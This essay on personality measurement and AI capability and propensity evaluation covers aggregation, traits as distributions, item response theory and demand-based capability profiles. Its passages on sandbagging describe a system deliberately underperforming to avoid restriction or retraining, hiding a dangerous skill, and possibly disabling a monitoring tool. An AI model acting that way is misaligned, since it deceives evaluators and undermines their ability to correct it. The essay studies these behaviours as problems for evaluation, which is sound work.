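Some psychologists replied that a correlation of 0.30 is not so small. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter by David Funder, puts the usual ceiling at 0.30 or 0.40. It equates 0.40 with predictions that are right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the same conversion, 0.30 gives 65%. The chapter also cites a large review of experiments in social psychology, in which the typical effect of changing the situation was equivalent to a correlation of only 0.21. However, each experiment changes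 only one or two features of a situation, such as whether the person is in a hurry, and the many differences between a classroom and a party could together have a much larger effect.

### Aggregation

In 1979, the psychologist Seymour Epstein accepted that single acts are hard to predict, but argued that researchers should average behaviour over many occasions, because the chance influences on each occasion tend to cancel out.

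Suppose that any two acts by the same people, in different situations, correlate at r = 0.10. If the total variation among people in one act is 1, then 0.10 of it comes from lasting differences between them and 0.90 from everything else, such as mood, company and chance. Averaging 20 acts leaves the lasting part at 0.10. If the other influences are independent from one act to the next, it reduces their part to 0.90/20 = 0.045. The lasting differences now make up 0.10/0.145, or 0.69, of the variation in the average. This is also the correlation to expect between one 20-act average and another. For k acts, the general rule is the Spearman-Brown formula:

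r_k = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With k = 20 and r = 0.10, it gives 2/2.9 = 0.69. Even Newcomb's 0.14 would give 0.77 for averages over 20 situations.

Even an average of many acts predicts a single further act poorly. Under the same assumptions, a 20-act average correlates with one further act at only 0.26. Averaging infinitely many acts would raise this only to the square root of 0.10, about 0.32. Mischel's 0.30 and Epstein's 0.69 could therefore both be right about the same people, because the first is for predicting a single act and the second is for predicting an average. An employer who wants to know whether someone will usually be punctual can use the average. An AI evaluator often needs the same kind of information, but may also need to know what an assistant will do with one large payment, and the lower figure applies to that case.

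Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, compare such averages to climate. It is useful to know that San Francisco is generally cooler and wetter than Los Angeles, but a meteorologist who studied only averages could not explain why the weather changes from day to day.

### If-then patterns

Averaging a person's behaviour across situations treats the variation as noise. Mischel and Yuichi Shoda suspected that some of this variation was a stable part of the person. Mischel gives the example of two people who are equally aggressive on average. One bullies people he has power over and is friendly to people who have power over him, while the other does the reverse, so the two would treat an employee differently.

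To look for such patterns, Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright observed children aged 7 to 13 at a summer camp over six weeks, for an average of 167 hours per child. Many of the children had behaviour problems. The researchers recorded how each child behaved in five kinds of situation: when another child teased or threatened them, when another child approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised them, warned them or gave them a time-out. They then compared each child with the average child in the same situation, to separate the child's own pattern from general tendencies such as reacting badly to teasing.

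One child was much more verbally aggressive than the others when an adult warned him, but less aggressive than average when another child was friendly. For another child, friendly approaches brought out the most aggression. To see whether these patterns lasted, the researchers computed each child's pattern from two separate sets of occasions and correlated them. If the variation were only noise, the average correlation should have been zero. It was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly or helpful talk. These values show that the patterns were real, but most are modest and leave much of the variation unexplained.

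The method depends on picking situations that matter to the people in them. Earlier researchers had often used places, such as the dining hall or the playground. The camp researchers instead asked children and staff to describe other children, and noted the conditions included in the descriptions, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". They sorted these conditions by whether the encounter was pleasant and whether it involved an adult or another child. An evaluator could similarly ask an AI system's daily users when it behaves differently. Somebody at the firm in the earlier example might have noticed that assistant B is quicker to pay when the manager is away.

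### Traits as distributions

In 2001 William Fleeson proposed that a trait is a distribution of momentary states, which keeps both the average and the variation. He had people report several times a day, over two or three weeks, how they were acting at that moment. The typical person showed nearly every level of each Big Five trait in that time, yet people's averages were highly stable. On this view, calling someone extraverted means that their distribution is centred further towards the extraverted end. The width of the distribution can also be characteristic of them.

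Such distributions overlap a good deal. In an invented example, Ana's extraversion averages 4.5 on a seven-point scale and Ben's averages 3.5, each with a standard deviation of 1. If both distributions are bell-shaped and we compare the two people at random moments, Ben will be acting more extraverted than Ana about 24% of the time. It is still correct to describe Ana as more extraverted, but a propensity reported as a single number leaves out the spread. An AI system that is cautious on average could still be reckless fairly often if its distribution is wide enough.

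### Is a trait a cause or a summary?

People often use traits to explain behaviour, as in "she talks to strangers because she is extraverted". This explains her behaviour if extraversion is something in her that produces the talking. If "extraverted" only means that she talks to strangers and does similar things, the sentence is circular.

In his 1904 paper, Spearman left the nature of his general factor for later work, but he came to think of it as a kind of "mental energy", according to Science News' *Essence of g*. Guilford and Guilford (1934) hoped that Spearman's technique might also settle whether extraversion was real. Mischel objected to this way of thinking. Bay Path University's *Rotter and Mischel* explains that he complained that trait theorists observed people's responses and inferred hidden mental structures with lasting effects on behaviour.

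Factor analysis cannot show whether a factor is a cause or only a summary, as Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916. If the mind had 1,000 small, unrelated abilities, and each test drew equally on a random 500 of them, any two tests would share about 250, so their results would correlate at about 250/500 = 0.5. A table of 0.5s would fit Spearman's model perfectly, with a loading of 0.71 on every test, even though this mind has no general ability. The factor would still summarise the results well and predict how someone would do on a new test that draws on the same pool of abilities, but it would not cause the results.

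Denny Borsboom and colleagues took up the dispute in 2003, arguing that the standard factor model makes sense only if the trait exists independently of the test and causes the answers. An index of socio-economic status, by contrast, summarises things like income, so a pay rise raises the index but is not caused by it. If honesty is a common cause of an AI system's behaviour, training that increases it should improve behaviour everywhere. If honesty is a summary, a developer could raise the system's honesty score by training it to stop inventing citations, yet it might misreport its own mistakes as often as before.

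A trait may be a cause of behaviour or only a summary of it. AI researchers can investigate which it is more directly than psychologists can, because steering lets them change a suspected cause inside the model and see which behaviours change with it. The answer matters most when the tasks change, because a summary of behaviours with no common cause is then more likely to fail.

### Differences between people and changes within one person

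Borsboom and colleagues also pointed out that a trait could explain why people differ without describing anything that happens inside any one of them. The Big Five, for example, come from correlations across many people, most of whom the researchers measured once. Peter Molenaar developed this objection in 2004, arguing that a single person's changes over time need not follow the same dimensions.

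Suppose, for example, that one typist normally types 80 words a minute with 2 errors per 100 words, and another types 40 words a minute with 5 errors per 100. The faster typist is more accurate. But when she hurries to 100 words a minute, her errors rise to 4 per 100 words, and when the slower typist hurries to 60, his rise to 8. Each typist makes more mistakes when typing faster, so a manager who compared only the two typists and told everyone to type faster would get less accurate work.

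Molenaar used a mathematical condition called ergodicity to specify when the two kinds of structure must agree. It requires that everyone follow the same statistical process and that this process not change over time. People generally don't meet this condition, because they learn, age and differ in how they react.

In AI systems too, abilities or tendencies that vary together across systems may not change together within one system. Larger models trained on more text might be better at both mathematics and history, so a factor analysis across models would yield one general ability factor. Further training on mathematics alone could still leave a model's performance in history unchanged or make it worse. Similarly, even if cautious models tend to be honest, instructing a particular model to be more cautious may not make it more honest. An evaluator who wants to know how a change will affect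 one system has to test the change on that system.

### What carries over to AI

Evaluators can vary the test conditions for one AI system far more freely than psychologists can for one person. As Romero-Alvarado and colleagues note, an AI system can take thousands of test items, which is rarely feasible with people. An evaluator can also copy the system, give each copy a different version of the same task, and reset it so that it has no memory of the last one. A child can't be reset, so being teased once may affect how the child reacts the second time. With a copied model, the evaluator can repeat one prompt a hundred times to measure the randomness in its answers, then change a single detail to measure the effect of the situation. Fleeson's participants could not repeat exactly the same situation, so their distributions combined randomness with the effects of different situations.

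Averages over many tests are also very stable. With r = 0.10, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.99 for averages of 1,000 acts. But this assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the situations that matter. A thousand runs of one prompt measure behaviour on that prompt very precisely but provide no evidence about behaviour on other prompts.

Experimental psychology offers a way to choose more informative tests. Voudouris, writing for a research centre at Cambridge, recalls a nineteenth-century account of a cat that had learned to open a latched door. She might have understood the latch, copied people, or learned by trial and error. Each explanation implies something different about how she would manage with an unfamiliar door. Researchers applied the same reasoning to early language models that seemed to understand other people's beliefs. Told about a bag of popcorn labelled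 "chocolate", several models correctly answered that someone who had read only the label would expect chocolate. When the researchers made the bag transparent, models still answered "chocolate", although the person could now see the popcorn. Changing that one detail showed that the original answer wasn't evidence of a broad capability.

The human traits themselves are less safe to apply to AI systems than the methods for studying them. Romero and colleagues include the Big Five among their 28 propensities because so many researchers use them, and others have given models personality questionnaires written for people. But the Big Five summarise how people differ from one another, and evidence about people does not show that AI systems differ in the same ways. Romero and colleagues raise a similar doubt about another distinction in their list, noting that in people psychologists separate valuing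 achievement as a social standard from needing to achieve, but may not be able to do so in AI.

To find out how AI systems differ, evaluators would need a large sample of them, but AI systems are less independent of one another than the people psychologists study. Many models learned from much the same text, and many were derived from other models. For example, the developers of DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, whose reasoning scores appeared earlier, took a model from the Qwen family and trained it on the output of a DeepSeek model. It would therefore be a mistake to count it, Qwen and DeepSeek as three independent cases.

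Similarity within model families can make a sample much less informative than its size suggests. Suppose an evaluator tests 10 models from each of 10 families, and scores within a family correlate at 0.8. The 100 models would give an estimate of the average score only about as precise as one from 100/(1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 12, unrelated models. A factor analysis of their benchmark results could mostly reflect differences between a few developers, and adding another large family might change the factors. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues avoid part of this problem by rating each task's demands against a written scale, so that a system's position does not depend on which other systems the evaluator tested.

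## How does a capability differ from a propensity?

Psychologists use different tests for best and usual performance, but Voudouris and colleagues separate capabilities from propensities by asking what changes the behaviour. If an assistant makes more mistakes as sums get longer, that reflects a capability, whereas giving riskier advice when the user sounds desperate reflects a propensity. A single bad answer could come from either, and an evaluator who can't tell the two apart will fill in the profile wrongly.

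### How to measure a disposition

Capabilities and propensities are both dispositions, so an evaluator can measure them the way an engineer measures fragility, by striking identical glasses with increasing force and noting when they break. In the expression p(v | π, θ), v is the breaking, π is the force, and θ is whatever properties of the glass matter. For an AI system, the evaluator varies the situation instead of the force and records how often the behaviour occurs.

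For arithmetic, v is a correct final answer, and π might include the number of steps, the number of digits and the amount of carrying. The result is a curve, or a surface if several features vary. It might fall gently as the numbers get longer and sharply after the sixth step. An evaluator who needs one number can take one from the curve, such as the largest number of steps at which the system still nearly always succeeds.

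For a propensity, π contains features that make an act more or less attractive without making it harder. Voudouris and colleagues imagine a system with rules against giving certain advice. The evaluator varies how well the user justifies the request, how urgent the need seems and whether anyone appears to be monitoring the conversation. They call this a propensity for honesty, although the behaviour is closer to obeying a rule, which shows how easily a label can misdescribe what is measured. They also expect the curves for capabilities and propensities to have different shapes. Success normally falls as a task gets harder, but an incentive can make a behaviour more or less likely, and a system can be too honest for some tasks as well as not honest enough.

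Voudouris and colleagues take three commitments from the philosophy of dispositions. The most demanding is that a disposition needs a causal basis, meaning that properties of the system and the situation together produce the behaviour and don't merely correlate with it. If all the long sums in a test also used an unfamiliar layout, the evaluator would have to vary length and layout separately to find out which caused the errors. The second is that dispositions come in degrees, so "can it do arithmetic?" is a poor question. The third is that dispositions allow comparisons between systems, even systems that nobody has tested under the same conditions. Comparison is easiest when the scale uses units of the task, such as steps or digits, and much harder when difficulty only means how many other systems failed. Voudouris and colleagues criticise many statistical models of test results for defining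 difficulty in this second way.

Evaluators also have to say which configuration of the system they tested, because the result depends on the settings and tools as well as the model. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, therefore want evaluators to report the version tested, its settings and tools, and any limit on how much text it could process. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, write that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, particularly for systems whose capabilities depend on prompts and tools.

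### Why a benchmark average is not a measurement

Most capability tests report the percentage of correct answers on a benchmark. Voudouris and colleagues consider a model that scores 62.5% on MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems. They compare this score to a temperature reading taken by someone who knows nothing about thermal expansion. The person dips eight things into a cup of tea, including tubes of unknown liquid, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. Five of the eight react, so the person records the temperature as 62.5%. Hotter tea would tend to give a higher figure, but so could a different set of objects, and the figure can't distinguish between temperatures at which all eight react.

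Models with the same test score can have very different dispositions. One model might solve every problem of up to five steps and none that are longer, while another solves 62.5% of problems at every length. If 62.5% of the test problems have five steps or fewer, both models score 62.5%. On a new test with only longer problems, the first model scores zero and the second still scores 62.5%.

Evaluators usually measure propensities by red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Voudouris and colleagues object that testers explore only a small part of the possible situations, limited by what they can imagine. When testers succeed, they still don't know whether the system misbehaves only under a contrived prompt or also in many ordinary situations. Some evaluators instead run uplift studies, which test whether people can do something dangerous with a system's help. Those results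 also depend on the people's skills, motivation and teamwork, so it is unclear how much of a result is due to the system.

Many benchmarks have more basic problems. Voudouris and colleagues cite a review of 445 benchmarks for language models. Nearly half were meant to measure something whose definition was contested or missing, and fewer than one in six used statistical tests to support comparisons between models.

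Some tasks, such as designing a virus, are too dangerous to test. Voudouris and colleagues suggest finding harmless tasks that share the relevant demands, measuring the curve on those, and extending it to the dangerous tasks. Engineers similarly estimate the strength of a material without breaking it. Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that the main scientific problem is finding demands common to both kinds of task.

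Their criticism matters most when the tasks change. They accept that a benchmark with a representative sample of problems estimates how often the model will succeed on similar problems, and a firm whose work resembles the benchmark may need nothing more. Red-teaming can also settle some questions. If one set of working weapon instructions would be a disaster, a developer who has seen the model produce them once does not need the whole curve. Their alternative is still mostly a plan, since the paper's arithmetic and honesty examples contain no data.

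### What a system could do if it tried

A system can fail at something it is able to do, so a definition of capability has to allow for lack of effort. On the conditional account that Harding and Sharadin (2024) give in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, a model has a capability if, under some conditions, such as a particular prompt and settings, it would reliably succeed if it tried.

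A system is "trying" to do a task, in the sense used here, if the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at the task. This does not require a will or a conscious aim. Harding and Sharadin illustrate this with a man who correctly separates Ming vases from forgeries. If the forgeries in the room happen to be the most battered vases, he might only be sorting by wear. Similarly, BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but much of its success came from shortcuts, such as assuming that a conclusion follows if it shares enough words with the premises. Its performance fell when researchers wrote examples in which the shortcuts gave wrong answers.

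One way to test whether a model is trying to answer a question is to change the question in ways that should affect the answer and in ways that shouldn't. If a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34, it should give a different answer for 24 + 34 but the same answer for "the sum of 23 and 34". A model instructed to answer 57 to everything would get the original question right but fail this test. The evaluator runs many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the answers where the model was not trying, and checks how often it succeeded on the rest. If it succeeds reliably under any one set of conditions, it has the capability. The evidence gets weaker as the evaluator discards more answers.

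This account and the dispositional one fit together fairly well. Harding and Sharadin explain which failures to ignore, and Voudouris and colleagues explain what to plot the remaining results against. An evaluator who varies difficulty therefore needs to keep the incentives at a level where the system tries, because otherwise a capability curve may partly reflect a propensity.

However, the test for trying can miss deliberate failure. Suppose a model works out each sum correctly and then adds one. It answers 58 for 23 + 34 and 59 for 24 + 34, and rewording the questions doesn't change its answers. The model passes the test for trying to add but gets every answer wrong, so the evaluator would conclude that it can't add under those conditions, although anyone who noticed the pattern would conclude that it can. Harding and Sharadin accept that their behavioural test is only one way to judge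 which explanation is best, and that evaluators may sometimes have to examine the model's internal representations.

### Propensities that depend on capabilities

Many familiar propensities are partly capabilities. To be truthful, a system must say what it believes and have true beliefs, whereas honesty requires only that it say what it believes. Training a model on more facts may therefore raise its truthfulness score without making it more honest. An evaluator can reduce this problem by using only questions the model knows the answer to, perhaps checking its activations for signs of that knowledge. Helpfulness and harmlessness also depend heavily on capability, because a system may have to foresee the effects of its advice. Bias against a group probably depends less on capability.

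European regulation mixes capabilities and propensities more freely. According to CSET, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires providers to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The law firm BCLP reports that the Code's examples of capabilities include carrying out cyberattacks and evading human oversight, while its examples of propensities include lawlessness, discriminatory bias, misalignment with human intent and unreliable performance.

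Unreliable performance is an odd entry in that list. If a model becomes less reliable as tasks get harder, Voudouris and colleagues would count this as a capability. Providers use the Code to look for sources of risk, so putting an item under the wrong heading does little harm there. It matters more to an evaluator, who uses the heading to decide whether to vary task difficulty or incentives.

### The same behaviour from opposite aims

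An AI system that gets a bookkeeping task wrong may be unable to do it, refusing to do it, or failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. An open refusal is easy to recognise, but a system can also refuse by claiming that it doesn't know how. Sandbagging is harder to detect because it looks like inability. A system might sandbag if a high score would lead its developer to restrict or retrain it.

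Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how serious the general problem is. They ask how an observer could infer what people want from what they do, given that people often act against their own interests. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which gives the value to the agent of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour. The observed behaviour is then p(R). They define a reversed planner, −p, which treats every reward as its opposite:

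(−p)(R) = p(−R)

If this reversed planner also has the opposite reward function, the two reversals cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

For example, suppose R assigns a value of 1 to a right answer and −1 to a wrong one. A competent planner chooses the higher value and answers correctly. −R reverses these values, but the perverse planner chooses the lower value, so it also answers correctly. A system that competently pursues right answers therefore behaves the same way as one that pursues wrong answers and always fails. Observing them in more situations would not help to tell them apart, because they behave identically in all of them.

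The perverse planner and its reward are together nearly as simple as the competent pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together, and reversing both takes only a little extra code. Some useless explanations may be simpler than either pair, such as a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward. They argue, but do not prove, that a sensible account of human wants is probably more complex than these. One could object that similar reasoning would stop physicists from using simplicity to separate laws of nature from starting conditions, so either the argument proves too much or simplicity alone was never enough in physics either.

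Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need assumptions that they cannot derive from behaviour alone. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. One such assumption might be that an agent usually gets what it wants when the choice is easy.

Both explanations fit everything the system does now, but they predict different behaviour if training improves the planner. A system that wants to be right would keep answering correctly, while one that wants to be wrong would start answering incorrectly.

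The dispositional account avoids part of this problem, because p(v | π, θ) describes behaviour without reference to what the system wants. But an evaluator estimating a capability still has to separate failures of ability from failures of effort.

### Varying difficulty and incentive separately

An invented example shows how far an experiment can help. An evaluator gives two systems, C and D, easy and hard bookkeeping tasks. In half the runs, the instructions warn that a high score will lead the developer to restrict the system. The table gives the share of tasks that each system gets right:

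| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | C 0.90, D 0.96 | C 0.90, D 0.24 |
| Hard tasks | C 0.20, D 0.80 | C 0.20, D 0.20 |

An evaluator who ran only hard tasks with the warning would see a success rate of 0.20 for both systems and might call them equally incapable. The other cells show that C's results change only with difficulty, whereas the warning cuts D's success rate to a quarter of its unwarned level at both difficulties. D can do most of the hard tasks but often underperforms when success has a downside.

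To make the reasoning explicit, let c be the chance that a system succeeds if it tries, and w the chance that it tries. If a system that doesn't try always fails, then

success rate = w × c

Suppose also that difficulty affects only c and the warning affects only w. Then dividing a system's hard score by its easy score in the same column cancels w. For C, this gives 0.20/0.90, or about 0.22. Because c cannot exceed 1 on the easy tasks, c cannot exceed about 0.22 on the hard ones. C therefore has little hidden ability, even if it was not always trying.

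That conclusion depends on C trying equally often on easy and hard tasks. If C could do 80% of the hard tasks but tried on only a quarter of them, with or without the warning, it would produce the same four numbers. This would be a sensible strategy for a system hiding a dangerous skill, since it has no reason to fail at easy tasks. The evaluator could add a condition in which C benefits from success. A higher score on the hard tasks would suggest that C had been holding back, but an unchanged score would not prove that it hadn't.

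The warning might also make the task harder, for instance by distracting the system. An equally long but irrelevant notice would help to check for this. The system also has to believe that the two conditions differ. If D suspected that every test had consequences, it might score 0.24 on easy tasks and 0.20 on hard ones in both columns. The same division would then show only that its ability on hard tasks lies between 0.20 and 0.83, a range too wide to be of much use.

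Even the original table is not enough to establish what D wants. D may be competently avoiding restrictions, or it may want restrictions and be perversely bad at getting them. The evaluator can rule out the second explanation only by assuming that D is reasonably good at pursuing its aims. A profile could instead record only that the warning cuts D's success by three quarters. That would help predict D's scores under similar warnings, but not whether D would also disable a monitoring tool to avoid being restricted.

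## How is a capability profile measured?

The evaluator who tested systems C and D used only two levels of difficulty. To place a system on a capability scale, an evaluator needs finer levels and a rule that turns the successes and failures at each level into one number. Many evaluators take that rule from item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for exams. All the methods below assume that the system is trying to succeed at the tasks.

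### The logistic curve

In IRT, an item is one question or task. The two-parameter logistic model gives the chance that a system succeeds on it:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The parameter a, known as discrimination, sets how sharply success falls as items get harder. A system with an ability of 3 has these chances:

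| Difficulty b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| a = 3 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

An ability of 3 therefore means an even chance of success at level 3, and the system will fail many items below that level if a is small. If a firm wants 95% success from a system with an ability of 3, it can assign tasks up to a difficulty of about 2 when a = 3, but has to stay below 0.1 when a = 1. A profile that lists only abilities leaves out this difference.

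### Estimating ability and difficulty together

In the traditional approach, the evaluator gives the same items to many systems, then estimates the abilities and difficulties that best explain which systems got which items right. The evaluator doesn't need to know beforehand how difficult the items are. Items that only the strongest systems answer correctly get high difficulty estimates, and systems that answer those items correctly get high ability estimates.

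Difficulties estimated in this way can change with the language of the items. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted IRT models to the answers of 102 language models on 250 maths problems, separately for each of 11 languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between languages was 0.54 when problems were ranked by difficulty and 0.19 when they were ranked by discrimination. Unrelated rankings would average about 0.09. Within each language, estimates from separate halves of the models agreed strongly, so noise alone does not explain the disagreement between languages.

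A system's score also depends on which other systems took the test. The formula contains only the difference θ − b, so adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. The evaluator therefore has to choose a zero point, and one convention is to use the average ability. Suppose three systems score −1, 0 and 1, and a new system joins that is 3 points better than the best of them. The average rises by 1, so the original three drop to −2, −1 and 0 even though their answers haven't changed.

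An evaluator could correct for that shift by adding a constant, but this won't help if the new system struggles with different items from the others, because then the difficulties change too. Zhou and colleagues consider this a bigger problem for AI than for people, since the human population is fairly stable and the population of models changes every year. Traditional IRT also can't estimate the difficulty of an item that no system has tried, and evaluators usually want to make predictions about new items.

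### Rating the demands of each item

Zhou and colleagues avoid both problems by rating what each item demands, without using any system's results. They then estimate a system's abilities from its answers alone.

Each of the 18 scales, or dimensions, has its own rubric. Eleven cover cognitive capabilities, such as logical reasoning and modelling other people's minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. Another rates how unusual a task is, because a model may have memorised a common question. The last rates how long the task would take a competent person, because ten easy sums marked as a single item give more chances for a slip than one sum does. A nineteenth figure, which is not a demand, records how hard the answer is to guess, and is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

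Each rubric describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above, with three example items per level. In one puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Working out where Sally will look for the marble might rate level 4 for modelling minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

To make levels roughly comparable across scales, the team used the rule of thumb that about one person in 10^(l − 1) can solve an item at level l. That is nearly everyone at level 1, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 roughly match elementary, middle, high-school, undergraduate and graduate education. These rates come from education statistics and the team's judgement, not from calibrating the items on samples of people.

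How rare an ability is among people may be a poor guide to what is hard for machines. Few people know the melting points of fifty metals, but a language model's training text may have included them many times. An evaluator can partly check for this by comparing a model's success rates at different levels. If level 4 is no harder for the model than level 2, the two rates will be about the same. The check has to use the raw success rates, because the curves that Zhou and colleagues fit to them always slope downwards. Some of their scales do much better on this check than others. For example, success falls steeply as tasks demand more attention, but much more gradually as they demand more knowledge of social science.

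### A language model as the rater

The test set, ADeLe, contains 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, so rating all of them on 18 scales takes 289,944 judgements. The team's human raters usually needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 items on one scale. At that speed, one person would need about 2,900 to 5,800 hours to rate the whole set. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the items. For each rating, the model received a rubric and an item, reasoned step by step and returned a whole number from 0 to 5.

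To check these ratings, five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 900 items, with three raters per item. They discussed large disagreements and settled small ones by majority vote. Agreement between GPT-4o and this consensus averaged 0.86 and was lowest, at 0.75, for knowledge of applied sciences. Agreement among the human raters before discussion was 0.83.

The index compares the spread of the ratings with the spread of random ratings. By the usual formula, two raters who always differed by one level would score about 0.83 on a six-level scale. A score of 0.86 is therefore good evidence that GPT-4o's ratings are close to the human consensus, though they may often be one level off. The human raters had also helped develop the method, so people who knew only the rubrics might have agreed less.

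A more basic objection is that a language model is judging how hard tasks are for language models. GPT-4o was one of the 15 models the team tested, and it also helped filter the items and grade the answers. If it misunderstood some kind of problem, it might fail those problems and also rate them as easy. However, the ratings helped predict success on tasks the predictor had not seen, which arbitrary ratings could not have done.

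### From success curves to a profile

The evaluator runs a system on the items and, for each dimension, plots its success rate against the level of demand. An item that demands level 2 reasoning might also demand level 5 chemistry, so failing it is poor evidence of weak reasoning. For each level of a dimension, Zhou and colleagues keep only the items on which no other demand is higher. They fit a logistic curve to the success rates and take the system's ability to be the demand level at which the curve crosses 50%. In practice they compute the area under the curve, which is almost the same number when the curve starts near 100%.

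For Meta's Llama-3.1-405B and knowledge of natural science, this leaves 3,785 items and gives an ability of 4.3. The model answers 62% of those items correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the 699 items at level 5 would lower that percentage to below 40%, but the success rate at each level and the ability would stay the same.

The measured ability still depends partly on the test, because one item can make several demands. A level 4 science item may also demand level 4 reasoning, so a system that reasons badly could get a low science score. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their curves depend on which demands occur together in the test set. One dimension, forming new concepts and abstractions, correlates at more than 0.8 with two others.

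Abilities above 5 need particular caution. They arise when a model succeeds on more than half of the hardest items, so the curve crosses 50% beyond the data. The crossing point then depends on an assumption that success falls to zero by level 20, and the fitting procedure gives this assumed point half of the total weight.

The 15 profiles differ in relative strengths as well as in overall level. Ability on the knowledge dimensions depends mostly on model size. Reasoning models do better at quantitative and logical reasoning, and also at picking out relevant information and modelling minds. The result for modelling minds is less certain because it is based on only about 300 items. In both the Llama and the DeepSeek families, the largest model was only slightly better than the second largest on nearly every dimension.

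The newest of these models date from around the start of 2025, and the team already lacked items hard enough for the best of them. They propose a second set of rubrics, from level 5 to level 10 and beyond, for items that now get the top rating. They also warn that a dishonest provider could use the published rubrics to choose which items a strong model should fail, so that its profile believably resembles a weaker model's.

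### How should the dimensions combine?

Predicting whether a system will succeed on an item requires a rule for combining the system's profile with the item's demands, and different rules can give opposite predictions. Suppose an item has demands of (3, 2, 4) on three dimensions and a system has abilities of (4, 4, 2). The average ability (3.3) exceeds the average demand (3), so a rule that compares averages predicts success. But a rule that requires the system to meet every demand predicts failure, because the system falls two levels short on the third dimension.

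The right rule depends on the task. Someone can recognise a friend by face or by voice, so good hearing can make up for poor eyesight, but excellent spatial reasoning can't make up for a driver never having learned to use the pedals. In one example, Zhou and colleagues predict that a system with abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) will fail an item with demands of (0, 4, 1, 0) because its second ability is too low. Averaging the abilities and demands would have led them to predict success. For most of their predictions, however, they train a separate model to learn from past results how the demands combine.

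*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, published in August 2026, instead uses a formula that covers both rules and everything in between. For each demand that an item makes, let mₖ be the system's ability minus the demand. The formula combines these margins into a "soft minimum":

m = −(1/τ) · ln(average of e^(−τmₖ))

When τ is close to 0, m is the ordinary average. As τ grows, the lowest margin counts for more, until m is simply the lowest margin. The margins in the example are 1, 2 and −2. If the chance of success is σ(m), the rules give:

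| Rule | Combined margin m | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Average (τ near 0) | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Soft minimum, τ = 1 | −0.97 | 0.28 |
| Soft minimum, τ = 2 | −1.45 | 0.19 |
| Weakest ability only | −2.00 | 0.12 |

The study uses τ = 1 based on a test with 20 simulated systems. Each system's answers were generated from a known profile, and the test measured how well that profile could be recovered from the answers. For the worst dimension, the correlation between true and estimated abilities was 0.61 with plain averaging, 0.76 at τ = 1 and 0.72 at τ = 2. But the same rule was used to generate the answers and to analyse them, so the test identifies the rule under which profiles are easiest to recover. Real systems might combine their abilities differently, which the study leaves to future work.

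### Eight dimensions for the workplace

The workplace study began with its own list of 18 capabilities and had two models from different companies, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, rate about 19,500 items. The models' ratings were almost unrelated for attention and prospective memory (remembering to do something later), with correlations of 0.09 or less, so the study dropped both capabilities. For the other 16, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.81, and the two ratings were within one level of each other on at least 74% of the items. GPT-4o tended to give higher ratings for cognitive flexibility and Gemini for semantic memory, so the study averaged their ratings.

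If the study had used only one rater, nobody would have noticed that the attention ratings were unreliable. The study responds to the circularity objection by arguing that the rater only applies rubrics written by people, and that rating is a separate role from being tested. However, Gemini 3 Flash was also one of the six systems the study profiled. Comparing two raters also can't reveal errors that both make.

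Many of the 16 remaining capabilities tended to occur together, since a demanding item usually requires several of them at once. The study merged those with similar patterns, leaving eight dimensions. The table gives the six systems' average ability on each. The last column shows how strongly the uncertainty about each ability is linked to the uncertainty about some other ability; 0 means the test separates it cleanly from the rest.

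| Dimension | Items that require it | Average ability | Strongest link to another estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory | 99% | 5.59 | 0.27 |
| Social cognition | 42% | 4.08 | 0.23 |
| Language | 100% | 4.02 | 0.40 |
| Information integration and control | 100% | 3.70 | 0.33 |
| Episodic memory | 50% | 3.23 | 0.31 |
| Action planning and simulation | 94% | 1.99 | 0.61 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 92% | 1.22 | 0.66 |
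| Object permanence | 36% | 0.29 | 0.73 |

The test separates the three weakest abilities least well, so their exact order is doubtful. At the other end, no item reaches level 5 on any dimension after the merging, so the figure for semantic memory is higher than any level in the test. Language has a similar problem, because 97% of the items demand only level 1 or 2.

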